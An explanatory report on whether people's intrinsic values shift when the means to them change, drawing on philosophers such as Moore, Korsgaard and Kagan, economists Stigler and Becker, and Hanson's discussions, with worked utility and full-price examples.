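# Whether intrinsic values change as the means to them change, and how stable human values are

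## What counts as a change in an intrinsic value

An intrinsic value is something a person values for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something they value only for what it helps bring about. Someone may want friendship or knowledge for no further purpose, but want a driving licence only because it lets them get to places. The means to an end are whatever a person must use, do or give up to reach it.

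Means change all the time. Prices fall, laws open or close careers, machines take over work that used to fill a day. People then behave differently, and philosophers and economists have long disagreed about whether their ends ever move as a result, or only their behaviour and beliefs. If twice as many people take up the piano after lessons halve in price, they may have come to care more about music. They may also care about music exactly as much as before and get more of it for their money. From outside these look alike, so it has to be clear first what would count as a change in an end. The definitions below are for individuals. (A population's average can move while nobody in it changes, because older people die and younger ones with other views reach adulthood, which demographers call cohort replacement.)

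### Ends and means

One way to find an intrinsic value is to keep asking why something is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of helping people in need. This is good because it satisfies their needs, which is good perhaps because it gives them pleasure. Eventually we reach something that just is good, meaning that its goodness does not derive from anything further along the chain. The entry is about what is good, but this report is about what people value, and a person can value something for its own sake even if it is worth very little.

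Writers on AI usually say "terminal value" where philosophers say "intrinsic value". Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* opens with someone who wants chocolate and pockets the car keys to drive to a supermarket that sells it. After hearing on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, the person takes the keys back out and orders a chocolate pizza by phone. The person wants chocolate throughout, but no longer has a reason to drive or take the keys.

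Yudkowsky then writes the distinction as a small decision procedure. It needs a list of actions, a list of outcomes, a number for how good each outcome is (its utility) and the probability of each outcome given each action. In his example a sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. With penicillin she survives with probability 0.9, and without it with probability 0.3. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

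- give penicillin: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- withhold penicillin: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

Penicillin has no utility of its own here, so all its value comes from the probabilities. A sibling who came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia would fight to keep it away from her, but the sibling's two utilities would not have changed.

In practice, people can be wrong about which of their values are intrinsic. Yudkowsky points out that "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" do not feel like different kinds of belief to the person who holds them. Someone who wants a ban to reduce crime may need a moment to notice that they want less crime for the sake of something else too. What people report about their intrinsic values is therefore evidence, but not proof.

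### What valuing consists of

In Minds Almost Meeting's *Can We Change Values?*, a podcast conversation with the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Agnes Callard describes valuing as a bundle of dispositions to believe, desire and feel. Someone who values a thing tends to believe that it is good, wants to have it or take part in it, and is liable to feel loss, jealousy or anger over it. Callard believes square dancing is valuable and is glad that it exists, but she does not value it in the full sense because she has no interest in doing it.

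The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has a longer list, which Kubala (2017) describes and partly disputes in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*. Scheffler's opera lover believes that opera is worthwhile, feels elation or disappointment over it, considers those feelings fitting, and treats opera as a reason when deciding what to do. Kubala thinks a person can have everything on that list except the belief. His character Rafael considers professional sport a waste of time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, Rafael starts watching the matches in pubs, learns about the players and is downcast when Germany loses the final. None of this embarrasses him, and he still says no if asked whether football is a worthy pursuit. This example seems true to life, and it means that a questionnaire about what people consider important will miss some of what they value.

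Kubala also offers a sign of merely instrumental valuing, which is that people would give the thing up without a sense of loss if they could get the same goods another way. A commuter feels no loss in giving up the bus once there is a faster tram. But this is only a sign, and Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, finds exceptions to all the obvious candidates for a strict test. Emotion is not a reliable test, since people scowl at a broken-down car that they value purely as transport. Neither is valuing a thing unconditionally, since a family heirloom matters to its owner only on condition that it came from a particular person, and many owners still seem to cherish it for itself. Irreplaceability also fails, because one pleasure may be as good as another just like it and still be an end, while a woman who has lost her partner's heirloom ring may accept no substitute for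 it, though she values it only for her partner's sake. Tenen proposes that to value a thing for the sake of something else is to take on certain reasons because one wants the thing to contribute to that something else.

Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, discuss whether a person still values something when the dispositions that usually accompany valuing it fade. They imagine Barak, who used to work hard at his relationship with Abby but is now seriously depressed. He no longer makes the effort, her good and bad news hardly affects him, and he gives her needs no special weight, yet he would sincerely say that he values the partnership. On what they call the surface-account, valuing consists in having the dispositions, so Barak no longer values the partnership. On their layer-account, valuing is an underlying mental state that represents the partnership as valuable and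 causes the dispositions, so he may still value it. Taken strictly, the surface-account implies that any deep enough slump in energy is a change in values.

### Value change, price response and belief change

Suppose a person starts doing more of something. There are at least three explanations, and they can be true together.

- **Value change:** what the person values for its own sake has changed, or one of their ends has gained or lost weight against the others.
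- **Price response:** an end has become cheaper or dearer, its weight is the same, and the person's behaviour has adjusted. The price that counts is the full price, meaning all the money, time and effort that one unit of the end costs.
- **Belief change:** the person now thinks differently about what an action will lead to, and the weights of their ends are the same.

In everyday talk, valuing something more can mean either that an extra amount of it is worth more or that it matters more compared with everything else. Hanson's example in Minds Almost Meeting is water. He would quickly die without it, but he hardly thinks about it because there is plenty. If it ran short, he would say that he valued it more, and in one sense he would be right, because one more glass is worth more when water is scarce. Economists call this marginal value. But water would matter to him as much as before compared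 with everything else in his life. Much of what people describe as coming to value something, after a scare or a shortage, may be a rise in its marginal value.

In *Premise one*, an essay defending the view that human values are malleable, Ammann (2023) divides value change into three kinds. In replacement, a new value takes the place of an old one on the same matter. For example, Anna used to eat meat, but she changed her mind about the moral standing of animals and is now vegetarian. In development, a person gains a value without losing any, as when Bob, who has always valued courage, comes to value compassion too. In refinement, a person keeps a value in a more elaborate form. Clara used to think honesty meant not knowingly saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out deceiving people by other means.

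Ammann requires that the change be substantial enough to show in how the person reasons and acts, and that it could have gone another way. Clara could have refined honesty differently, for instance by deciding which white lies are acceptable. If her later view had been bound to emerge, it would be better to say that a fixed value had unfolded. Ammann also excludes "pretend" change, where a person acts against their values at gunpoint.

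The second condition is hard to apply because nobody can rerun Clara's life. Whether Anna's case counts also depends on what she valued before. If she always cared about suffering, wherever it occurred, and has only now learned how much animals suffer, then her beliefs changed, not her intrinsic values. Ammann stipulates that Anna's values changed, but an observer who saw only her new diet could not know that.

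None of these kinds quite covers a change in how much weight someone gives one end relative to others, which may well be the most common change. Hanson and Callard argue over this in Minds Almost Meeting. Hanson says he used to want the usual markers of success and now cares more about other things, which he calls a re-weighting. Callard thinks the fundamental event is an addition, in which Hanson came to see the importance of something and the old aim receded. Either way, the balance between his ends has shifted, which is a value change in the sense defined above.

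A sceptic can still reply that every such change is shallow. Ammann considers this objection using an example similar to Yudkowsky's errand. A person wants the yellow box because they believe it holds chocolates, and loses interest on learning that it is empty. Garry, who has learned to love poetry, may likewise have only found another route to pleasure, which is all he ever wanted. Ammann answers that one can always invent a deeper and vaguer end that did not change (chocolate for the sake of tasty food, tasty food for the sake of pleasure), and that an explanation so easy to produce is uninformative. Knowing that Garry seeks pleasure does not help anyone predict whether he will like jazz. Her point does not refute the idea of deep fixed ends, which the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker made the basis of a general theory of behaviour. But it suggests naming the end before the means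 change, in terms specific enough that one could later find that the end had changed.

### Ten free hours

A small calculation shows how easily a price response passes for a value change. Someone has 10 free hours a week and divides them between music lessons and rest. Both are ends, and the person's utility is

a·ln(lessons) + (1 − a)·ln(rest hours)

where ln is the natural logarithm and a is the weight on lessons, here 0.3. Because of the logarithm, each further lesson adds less than the one before. The best division is the one at which another minute would add equally much on either side, and with this formula it always gives the fraction a of the time to lessons. A lesson takes 2 hours, travel included. The person therefore spends 3 hours on lessons, takes 1.5 of them a week on average, and rests for 7 hours.

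Now suppose a teacher moves in next door, so that a lesson takes 1 hour. Lessons double to 3 a week, but they still take 3 hours, or 30% of the free time, and the weight a has not changed. One more lesson would add half as much as before (a divided by the number of lessons, which falls from 0.2 to 0.1). This is the reverse of Hanson's water example. Suppose instead that the teacher doesn't move and the person comes to care more about music, so that a rises to 0.5. Lessons then increase to 2.5 a week and take half of the free time.

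| What happened | Weight a | Hours per lesson | Lessons a week | Share of time on lessons | Lessons if a lesson takes 2 hours again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 2 | 1.5 | 30% | 1.5 |
| Lessons get much cheaper | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 30% | 1.5 |
| Lessons get somewhat cheaper | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 30% | 1.5 |
| Music matters more | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Both at once | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |

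Someone who only counts lessons and sees them rise from 1.5 to 2.5 a week cannot tell whether the weight rose or each lesson shrank from 2 hours to 1.2. The share of time spent on lessons distinguishes the two, but only because the utility is logarithmic. If it used square roots instead, with a at about 0.48 so that the person still starts with 30% of the time on lessons, shortening a lesson from 2 hours to 1 would raise the share to about 46% with no change in weight. For a person who wants exactly 1.5 lessons a week, however long they take, the same change would lower the share from 30% to 15%. So a rising share of time or money is weak evidence of a value change unless we already know the shape of the person's utility, which we usually do not.

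Changes in belief complicate this further. Suppose a person's end is skill, lessons are the means to it, and they learn that each lesson teaches twice as much as they had thought. If their utility is logarithmic, they still take 1.5 lessons, but if it follows square roots, they take about 2.3, an increase of about half, even though the end is the same in both cases.

Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015) prove a more general result in *Prices versus preferences*. They model a consumer whose tastes can shift from one period to the next, and show that this consumer behaves exactly like one with fixed tastes who faces different "virtual" prices and a different budget. The virtual price of a good is its real price minus the taste shift divided by the marginal utility of income (what a little more income is worth to the consumer). In the lessons example, the person whose weight has risen to 0.5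 chooses just as they would have at 0.3 if a lesson took about 51 minutes and they had about 7.1 free hours. Adams and colleagues also prove that shifts in taste for a single good are enough to fit any finite record of prices and purchases, as long as the consumer never buys exactly the same amount of that good in two periods, so no such record can rule out taste change. They can, however, compute the smallest shifts that would account for the record.

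They apply the method to British tobacco consumption since 1980 and find that tastes shifted away from tobacco more among more educated groups. But "taste" in their sense covers more than intrinsic value. They expected tastes to change partly because people had become more aware of what smoking does to health, which is a change in belief. A smoker who quits after reading about lung cancer may value health and the pleasure of a cigarette exactly as before. The finding shows that something other than price affected consumption, but it leaves open whether anyone's intrinsic values changed.

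### The restored-costs test

Because choices under new conditions are ambiguous, better evidence comes from restoring the person's old beliefs and the time or money each option used to take, then seeing whether the old choices return. If they do, the person was responding to the changes in time, money or beliefs. If they do not, that counts in favour of a value change. In the table, the person whose lessons became shorter goes back to 1.5 lessons once a lesson takes 2 hours again, while the person who came to care more about music stays at 2.5. Where both changes happened, lessons fall from 5 to 2.5, and the greater weight on music explains the difference between 2.5 and the original 1.5.

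The test gives sensible answers in the awkward cases as well. Take away the gun, and the person who was acting under threat returns to what they did before. Barak's depression makes everything cost more effort. If his care for Abby comes back when the depression lifts, the test classes the episode as a response to a higher price. (A strict surface-theorist would object that he did not value the partnership in the meantime, so the test leans towards the layer-account.)

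Its main weakness is habit. Someone who has had three music lessons a week for a year may keep them up out of habit after the teacher moves away, and care no more about music than at the start. Waiting longer before checking helps, because habits can fade. Adams and colleagues use observations two years apart and cite evidence that this is long enough for tobacco habits to weaken. Other habits may last far longer. Logan and Rhode (2008) argue in *Moveable Feasts* that what we call tastes are often the residue of sensible choices made in the distant past, at the relative prices of that time, and that current prices and incomes fail to explain much of the variation in demand. If they are right, people may not go back to their old choices for generations after the old prices return, and it is not obvious whether to call what remains a habit or an end.

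People's old beliefs are harder to restore than old prices. In *Consumer Demand Under Price Uncertainty*, Coppejans, Gilleskie and colleagues show that forward-looking buyers of a habit-forming good plan around both current and expected prices, and test this on cigarettes. If a price cut restores the old price but a smoker thinks it is temporary, the smoker may not return to the old level of smoking, and that would tell us little about the smoker's values. After large social changes, nobody can restore the old conditions, so researchers have to use approximations, such as a subsidy that ends or a family that moves to a place where the old costs still apply.

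The test can also miss a real change in an intrinsic value. Suppose the weight people give an end depends on the cost of reaching it, so that they care more about music itself when lessons are cheap and less when lessons are expensive. If the old cost returns, so do the old weight and the old choices. The test would count this as a price response, even though the weight changed twice. Detecting such changes requires evidence besides choices, such as what people defend, regret or grieve over while the new costs last.

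## Whether a thing's worth as an end can depend on its usefulness

Whether people's ends should change with the means is a separate question from whether they do. If what is worth valuing stays the same while prices and machines change, then someone whose ends change with the means was probably wrong either before the change or after it. But if a thing's worth as an end can depend on its usefulness, that person may have been right both times.

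### Moore's isolation test

The British philosopher G. E. Moore thought that worth as an end could not depend on use. In *Principia Ethica* (1903) he proposed imagining a thing "in absolute isolation", with nothing else in existence, and asking whether its existence would be good. Penicillin fails this test, since a universe with penicillin and no patients seems no better than an empty one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Moore also used the test against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for its own sake. He found it absurd that hedonists have to prefer a world of nothing but pleasure to one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love, beauty and moral qualities.

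Moore (1922), in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, turned the idea into a definition. A kind of value is intrinsic if whether a thing has it, and how much, "depends solely on the intrinsic nature of the thing in question". It follows, Moore says, that one and the same thing cannot have more of this value at one time or in one set of circumstances than in another, and that anything exactly like it must have the same amount. (Since "intrinsic value" already means something that a person values for its own sake, "worth in itself" is a less confusing name for Moore's notion.)

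To show what this rules out, Moore considers the theory that "better" means "better fitted to survive". The theory is objective, because which type of human being spreads is a matter of fact, regardless of anyone's feelings. But type A might spread under some conditions and type B under others, so A would be better than B in one place and worse in another. Moore thinks this is what really bothers people about the theory, and that it is also the fundamental objection to theories on which "good" describes somebody's attitudes.

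The definition permits more change than Moore does. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) point out that an object can have internal features it might have lacked, such as a ship's colour or one of its planks. A painting could therefore lose some of its worth in itself as it fades. But it cannot gain or lose such worth because of something outside it, like the price of paint or a fire that destroys the artist's other work.

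Moore still allows surroundings to matter, because he held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. For example, being conscious of a beautiful object is very good, though the consciousness and the object are each worth little alone. New surroundings can therefore make a whole better or worse while every part keeps its own worth. They can also make a thing more useful. If Moore is right, when a new machine seems to change what something is worth for its own sake, the value of a whole containing that thing has changed, its usefulness has changed, or people have changed their minds about its worth.

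*Two Concepts of Intrinsic Value* (Bradley 2006) discusses the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's objection that Moore and his followers contemplated isolated objects in private, among friends, and so overlooked goods such as meaningful work, athletic achievement, justice and freedom. Bradley finds the attack unjustified, and facts about Moore's social life don't refute his view. But many people value justice and winning a race for their own sake, and it is hard to say what it would mean for either to exist with nothing around it. A follower of Moore would have to consider the whole race, including the runners, in isolation.

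### Korsgaard's two distinctions

Moore assumed that whatever is good as an end is good in itself. Christine Korsgaard separated the two ideas in *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983). One of her distinctions is the familiar one between ends and means. The other is between things that have their worth in themselves and things that get it from another source. According to Langton (2007), Korsgaard blames much of the confusion in moral philosophy on a failure to keep the two distinctions apart.

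One of Korsgaard's examples is a mink coat, in a passage that Tucker quotes and disputes in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*. People who want a mink coat would not swap it for a plastic parka, even a warmer one. They might list the coat among the things they have always wanted, next to travel or peace of mind, so they want it as an end. But nobody would care about coats if people did not feel the cold, and the worth of a mink coat also depends on economic and symbolic conditions. Korsgaard therefore thinks that people value such luxuries for their own sakes on condition that they are useful. If winters became mild enough, a mink coat might no longer be worth having as an end, even though the coat itself had not changed.

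Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think Korsgaard conflates the features for which a thing is good with whatever makes those features count. In chess, the position on the board determines whether a move is legal, but only because of human conventions. Similarly, people's preferences might give a sunset its worth even if they prefer it purely for its colours. Its worth would then rest on its own features, though people conferred it. This criticism doesn't undermine the mink coat example, because the coat's usefulness is one of the features for which people value it.

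### Kagan's argument from Lincoln's pen

Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, argues from the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation, the order of 1863 that declared enslaved people in the rebelling states free. Step by step, the argument is this:

1. The pen was very useful, because it was the actual means by which a great deal of good came about.
2. That use is long over. (Kagan sets aside the use that historians, collectors and museums may still have for the pen.)
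3. Even so, people could reasonably value the pen for its own sake. The world is richer for its existence and would be worse if someone destroyed it.
4. Without its history of use, the pen would probably have no worth as an end.
5. So its worth as an end depends on its relations to other things, and mostly or wholly on its having been useful.

If this is right, two pens could be exactly alike but differ in their worth as ends, which Moore said was impossible. The usual contrast between worth as an end and worth as a means would also be mistaken. John Dewey had attacked the division between ends and means long before, on broader grounds. Kagan claims only that philosophers should leave the possibility open. His argument depends on the claim that the world would be worse without the pen, which he presents as something we might want to say.

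The pen is also a limited example of changing means, because nobody can undo a past use. Its worth as an end could have risen when Lincoln signed with it, but would not fall when people stopped writing with such pens. The mink coat is a better example of worth that can fall, and perhaps so are two others that Tucker lists from Kagan, a capable racing car and skill at cooking. A racing car that no longer runs has presumably lost any worth it had for being capable.

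A thing's worth as an end may depend on its availability as well as its usefulness. The philosopher Monroe Beardsley observed that the Post Office could take away a rare stamp's value by printing a few hundred million more copies, without altering the stamp itself. He concluded that the stamp is not valuable for its own sake. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that this assumes what is in dispute, that a thing can be valuable for its own sake only because of features it has in itself. A collector wants the stamp partly because it is rare, unlike Hanson's water, which people want for drinking however much of it there is.

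### Whether the state of affairs has the worth instead

A defender of Moore can say that a fact about the pen, rather than the pen itself, has worth as an end. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that only facts can have such worth, and Bradley suggests the fact that Lincoln used this pen to sign the Proclamation. Lincoln's use is external to the pen, but it is part of this fact, so the fact can have its worth by its own nature, and always to the same degree.

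If the fact that Lincoln used the pen is what has worth as an end, then burning the pen destroys nothing with such worth, because it will still be true that Lincoln used it. Anyone who agrees with Kagan that burning it makes the world worse must find that worth in a fact that stops being true when the pen burns, such as that the pen Lincoln used still exists. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that this gets the explanation backwards, since it seems good for such a thing to exist only because the thing itself is valuable. They also doubt that anyone can identify the right state. It might be the thing's existence or its continued existence, or perhaps nothing about its existence is good and it would merely be bad if someone destroyed it wilfully.

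One reason to attribute worth to states rather than things is that preferences seem to be about states. Someone who prefers an apple to an orange prefers having or eating the apple, so if being good means being worth preferring, then goodness belongs to states. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that people also cherish, protect and respect things, and that these attitudes concern the things themselves.

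Bradley denies that states get their worth from the things in them. Jane might be mildly happy for ten seconds, extremely happy for ten years or extremely unhappy for ten years. She is equally part of all three states, yet they differ greatly in value, so her own worth cannot determine theirs. This is a good point, but the pen's importance could still be part of why its survival is good. Bradley himself finds it plausible that none of the three states would have any value if Jane did not matter.

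Even if the reply succeeds, it keeps worth constant only by letting the states change. Steering a ship by the stars when lives depend on it is a different state from doing so for fun beside a working satellite receiver. Each may have a fixed worth, and the first may be worth more. A sailor could then be right to care less about the skill once receivers are common, even though neither state's worth has changed. Anyone can account for any apparent change in worth this way, by adding more of the circumstances to the description of the state. (Ammann made a similar complaint about people who explain away every value change by inventing a deeper end.) Moore's principle survives, but it no longer gives people a reason to go on valuing the same activities when conditions change.

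### Sentimental value and two kinds of worth

Tucker argues that Kagan's example contradicts itself, because a thing that has worth as an end does not owe that worth to the worth of something else. Kagan thinks the pen has worth as an end because it was useful, but its usefulness was valuable only because what it brought about was good. Tucker concludes that the pen owes its worth to that good, and so does not have worth as an end. Tucker thinks the pen has sentimental value instead, which is the capacity to stir people's feelings and can differ from one person to the next. The same goes for the mink coat, which is tied to its admirer's hopes. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness*, a 2009 blog post, draws a related distinction for mementos. Someone can value a memento's link to a loved person in its own right, but this leaves open whether the memento itself is what they ultimately care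 about.

The argument works well against the pen, since few people would treasure it in the same way if the Proclamation had done only harm. It works less well against a kind of worth that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, where a thing has worth in its own right because it is a means to something else, regardless of what that other thing is worth. The racing car may be an example. Tucker puts it in the same class as the pen, but people can admire how well the car does its job while thinking that it hardly matters who wins a race, so its worth does not obviously come from the worth of winning.

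Bradley also suggests that philosophers use "intrinsic value" to mean both what makes the world better and what makes something deserve a certain kind of treatment, such as respect or care. Lincoln's pen could deserve careful treatment because of its history without making the world better. This seems the most plausible view of the pen. On this view, whether people have reason to cherish something can depend on how someone used it, even if Moore was right about what makes a world good.

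### Three descriptions of a historical shift

A society might at first regard wild land as a source of timber and danger. As farms and roads spread, wild land might become rare and safe to visit, and people might come to value it for its own sake. How to describe this change depends on what makes an end good. Korsgaard's *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value* contrasts objectivism, rationalism and subjectivism about good ends, which roughly match what philosophers now call realism, constructivism and subjectivism.

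Realists think that things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. Moore was one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005). A realist who accepts the isolation test would call the new love of wild land a discovery if such land was always worth valuing, and an error if it never was. But a realist need not accept the test, because a theory can be objective and still let worth vary with circumstances, as Moore's own example of fitness to survive shows. A realist who agrees with Kagan could say that wild land became more worth valuing as it became rare, and that both generations judged correctly.

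For a constructivist, good ends are the ones that sound practical reasoning arrives at, and there is no further fact for the reasoning to match. Korsgaard's view is of this kind, since she thinks that rational choice confers worth on people's ends. The shift is then a new result of practical reasoning in new circumstances. The grandparents who felled the forest may have reasoned well, and so may the grandchildren who protect what is left. A constructivist can still criticise the change if it came about badly, for instance because a travel company deceived everyone. (Korsgaard considers how far values may follow material conditions in her reply to the historian Ian Morris.)

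A subjectivist thinks that what is good depends on what people desire, enjoy or take an interest in. If people's attitudes to wild land change, what is good for them changes too, and neither generation need have been wrong. Moore's description of subjectivism also includes attitudes that people would have under certain conditions, so a subjectivist who appeals to well-informed desires can say that the earlier generation was mistaken about what it would have wanted if well informed. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen add that preferences might confer worth on things even in situations where people would lack those preferences. By the same reasoning, a subjectivist today could say that wild land was already worth protecting in 1600, judged by present preferences, and that only attitudes have changed since.

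One can talk about what is good for people without being a subjectivist. Korsgaard (2025) argues in *Natural History of the Good Selections* that everything good must be good for someone. A person who accepts this can still think that people often misjudge what is good for them.

All three descriptions fit the same history, so surveys of changing attitudes cannot show which is right. They could still raise a problem for realism if they showed that people repeatedly discover the worth of things just when caring about them becomes easy. A realist could answer that people have a motive to overlook a thing's worth when caring about it would require large sacrifices.

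## The case that ends stay fixed and only costs and beliefs change

People's ends may never change with the means, whether or not they should. The best-known version of this view is in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), by the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker. The title is a Latin saying that there is no arguing about tastes, usually because they differ and nobody can reason anyone out of them. Stigler and Becker suggest instead that there is nothing to argue about, because tastes are like the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They want economists to explain all widespread or lasting behaviour by prices and incomes, without ever saying that tastes changed.

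### The full price of an end

Stigler and Becker use "tastes" to mean a household's utility function over what they call commodities, the things it ultimately wants. In their theory, this function stays the same while costs and skills change. Households produce commodities by combining the goods they buy with time and skill, and they get utility from the commodities rather than from the goods. For example, a concert ticket, an evening and a trained ear together produce enjoyment of music. The claim that tastes stay fixed would sound absurd if tastes were likings for particular goods. Someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla now would ordinarily say that their tastes had changed, as Callahan (2001) points out in an article with the same Latin title as Stigler and Becker's.

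Commodities are close to intrinsic values, but a person might want a commodity such as social distinction for the sake of something else.

The full price of a commodity follows from the household's budget. Suppose that one unit takes x units of a good costing p each, plus t hours, and that the person earns w an hour. They have T hours altogether and an income V from other sources. If they produce Z units and work the rest of the time, their spending equals their income when

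p·x·Z = w·(T − t·Z) + V

Moving the lost wages to the left gives

(p·x + w·t)·Z = w·T + V

The right-hand side is what the person would have if they worked every hour, which economists call full income. Each unit of the commodity uses up p·x + w·t of this income, so its full price is the money cost plus the wage times the hours. With several commodities, the left-hand side is a sum of such terms.

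A full price can therefore change while shop prices stay the same. A pay rise, for instance, raises the full price of an hour of reading. Stigler and Becker infer that when a husband earns a lot, his wife is more likely to be the one who has read the latest books. This inference depends on people being able to exchange an hour of free time for an hour's pay. For someone who is retired or can't get more shifts, an hour is worth whatever else they would have done with it, which is harder to observe.

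### Growing devotion without a change of taste

The economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music someone hears, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become, and he treated this as a change in the person. Stigler and Becker think the person has become better at listening. Experience builds what they call music capital, so each hour of listening yields more enjoyment.

Suppose a listener earns £20 an hour and spends £5 on tickets and recordings for each hour of listening. As a beginner, they need 2 hours to get one unit of enjoyment, so its full price, with their time valued at their wage, is 2 × £5 + 2 × £20 = £50. A few years later they need only 1 hour, and the full price is £25. How they respond depends on their elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which they increase their enjoyment when its price falls by 1%.

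| Listener | Full price of a unit | Units a week | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | £50 | 2 | 4 |
| Experienced, elasticity 0.5 | £25 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Experienced, elasticity 1 | £25 | 4 | 4 |
| Experienced, elasticity 2 | £25 | 8 | 8 |

Stigler and Becker accept that an experienced listener, with the same tastes as before, always enjoys more music but spends more time on it only if their elasticity of demand for music is above 1. Their theory therefore does not explain every growing passion. Greater skill alone cannot explain why someone whose demand for music is inelastic spends more and more hours at the piano.

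Listening now also saves time later. If each unit of enjoyment today saves the beginner 12 minutes of listening over the coming years, worth £5 in time and tickets, its price falls from £50 to £45. This saving shrinks as people age, because they have fewer years left to benefit from it. The theory therefore implies that young people will spend more time on music than their immediate enjoyment would justify, and that their devotion may weaken in old age.

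Stigler and Becker give no data on music. *Demand*, a handbook chapter on the economics of the arts, cites Favaro and Frateschi's finding, from Italian survey data, that people who make music listen to every kind, while those who don't mostly keep to popular music. This fits the idea that practice makes difficult music easier to enjoy, but it would also fit if people who already loved music took up an instrument, or if playing made them care more about it. The chapter also mentions a theory of "learning by consuming", in which people find out what they like by trying it, which would be a change in belief.

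### Heroin, habits, advertising and fashion

The same reasoning applies in reverse to harmful addictions. Each dose of heroin makes later doses less effective, so the full price of euphoria rises with use. If that price doubles and the elasticity of demand is 0.5, the user settles for about 0.7 times as much euphoria but takes 1.4 times as much heroin to get it. Stigler and Becker think that heroin use escalates because demand for euphoria was already insensitive to price, whereas people usually think that addiction causes the insensitivity. They infer that a tax will reduce the use of harmfully addictive goods only a little, but will greatly reduce the use of beneficially addictive ones. Researchers can test this prediction by measuring how consumption responds to taxes.

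When conditions change for good, young people usually change their behaviour more than old people do. In their discussion of custom, Stigler and Becker explain this without assuming that the old are more attached to traditional values. They argue that older people have spent decades acquiring skills and knowledge suited to the old conditions, and have less time left to benefit from learning new ones. The two generations could therefore have the same ends and still live very differently.

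Habit can also save effort. Suppose comparing shops takes time and trouble worth £C, an item costs £p just after a comparison, and its price rises by a fraction δ of p with each purchase until the next comparison. The cheapest plan is to compare shops once every √(2C/(δp)) purchases. If a comparison takes £10 worth of time and trouble, the item costs £5 and the price rises by 1% per purchase, that is once every 20 purchases, so a shopper could return to the same shop 19 times between comparisons without valuing loyalty.

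The economist John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that advertising creates new wants. Stigler and Becker think that advertising changes what people expect to get from a product. If someone believes that a £10 bracelet yields two units of prestige, prestige costs them £5 a unit. If an advertisement persuades them that the bracelet yields four, prestige costs £2.50 a unit and they may buy more bracelets, even if the advertisement is false. Stigler and Becker describe this as a fall in price, but in the terms defined earlier it is a change in belief.

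Stigler and Becker explain fashion, which looks like the clearest case of fickle taste, by a constant desire for social distinction. How distinguished a person is depends partly on their own efforts and partly on other people's. When the neighbours start dressing better, someone who dresses as before loses distinction and needs new clothes to regain it. People can therefore follow one fashion after another without any change in what they ultimately want.

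### Hanson's search for deeper values

Robin Hanson also suggests that social standing is an end that stays the same. His Overcoming Bias blog post *Old Folks See Culture Change* starts from standard decision theory, in which new information changes the probabilities a person gives to outcomes but never the utilities. Hanson writes that within his lifetime religion and patriotism have declined, people have become far more accepting of homosexuality, and parents have come to be expected to pay much more attention to their children. Older people have to decide whether to adopt the new values. If they are deciding, and standard decision theory is right, then the "values" they adopt or drop must be subgoals that serve deeper, constant goals.

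Hanson then asks what those deeper values could be. This is hard to answer because, as he remembers it, people of his age knew the arguments for the new values long ago and rejected them, so they cannot simply have learned something new. He tentatively suggests that each person wants the respect of their associates, and therefore adopts whatever prestigious people promote. He doubts this answer because such a value could not guide a whole community, and he suspects few people would be willing to embrace it. Many people also move to another culture and then follow the prestigious people there, which makes it unclear whose respect counts. Hanson ends the post by saying he doesn't know the answer.

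A change in prior beliefs could also explain why people accept an argument they once rejected. In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2008), the philosopher Richard Bradley describes three models. In the first, only the person's information changes. In the second, their prior beliefs can change too, but their fundamental desires stay fixed. In the third, their fundamental desires can also change. Hanson's observation about old arguments is a problem for the first model but not the second, because a person may come to find an old argument more plausible without learning new facts or wanting anything different.

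Decision theory also probably doesn't require constant values. In another post, *Why Modernist Value Changes?*, Hanson repeats that basic values should stay constant according to the theory, but says that humans often change theirs in response to changes around them. A reader who had specialised in decision theory as a graduate student replied that the theory requires a single value function for all the outcomes of one decision, but that a person can use a different function for the next. This seems right. The standard theory has no rule for revising utilities, but that is not evidence that people never revise them. Some writers instead treat the theory as a standard of rationality. Ammann notes that under expected utility theory, any change in a genuine value must be undesirable or irrational. Even if that is correct, people could still be irrational in this way quite often.

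Hanson's argument also depends on the claim that people choose their new values. But he writes that communities copy the values of prestigious people freely, even with abandon. A value that someone absorbs from their surroundings, as they might absorb an accent, may not serve any deeper goal.

In conversation with Agnes Callard on Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson applies the same approach on a smaller scale. Callard loves buying dresses but also wants some space left in her bedroom. Hanson says that buying many dresses is better described as a strategy than as a value. This is plausible for dresses. Callard argues more generally that people can assess one value only in light of another that they hold fixed at the time. But they may question that other value later, so it doesn't follow that any value stays fixed throughout.

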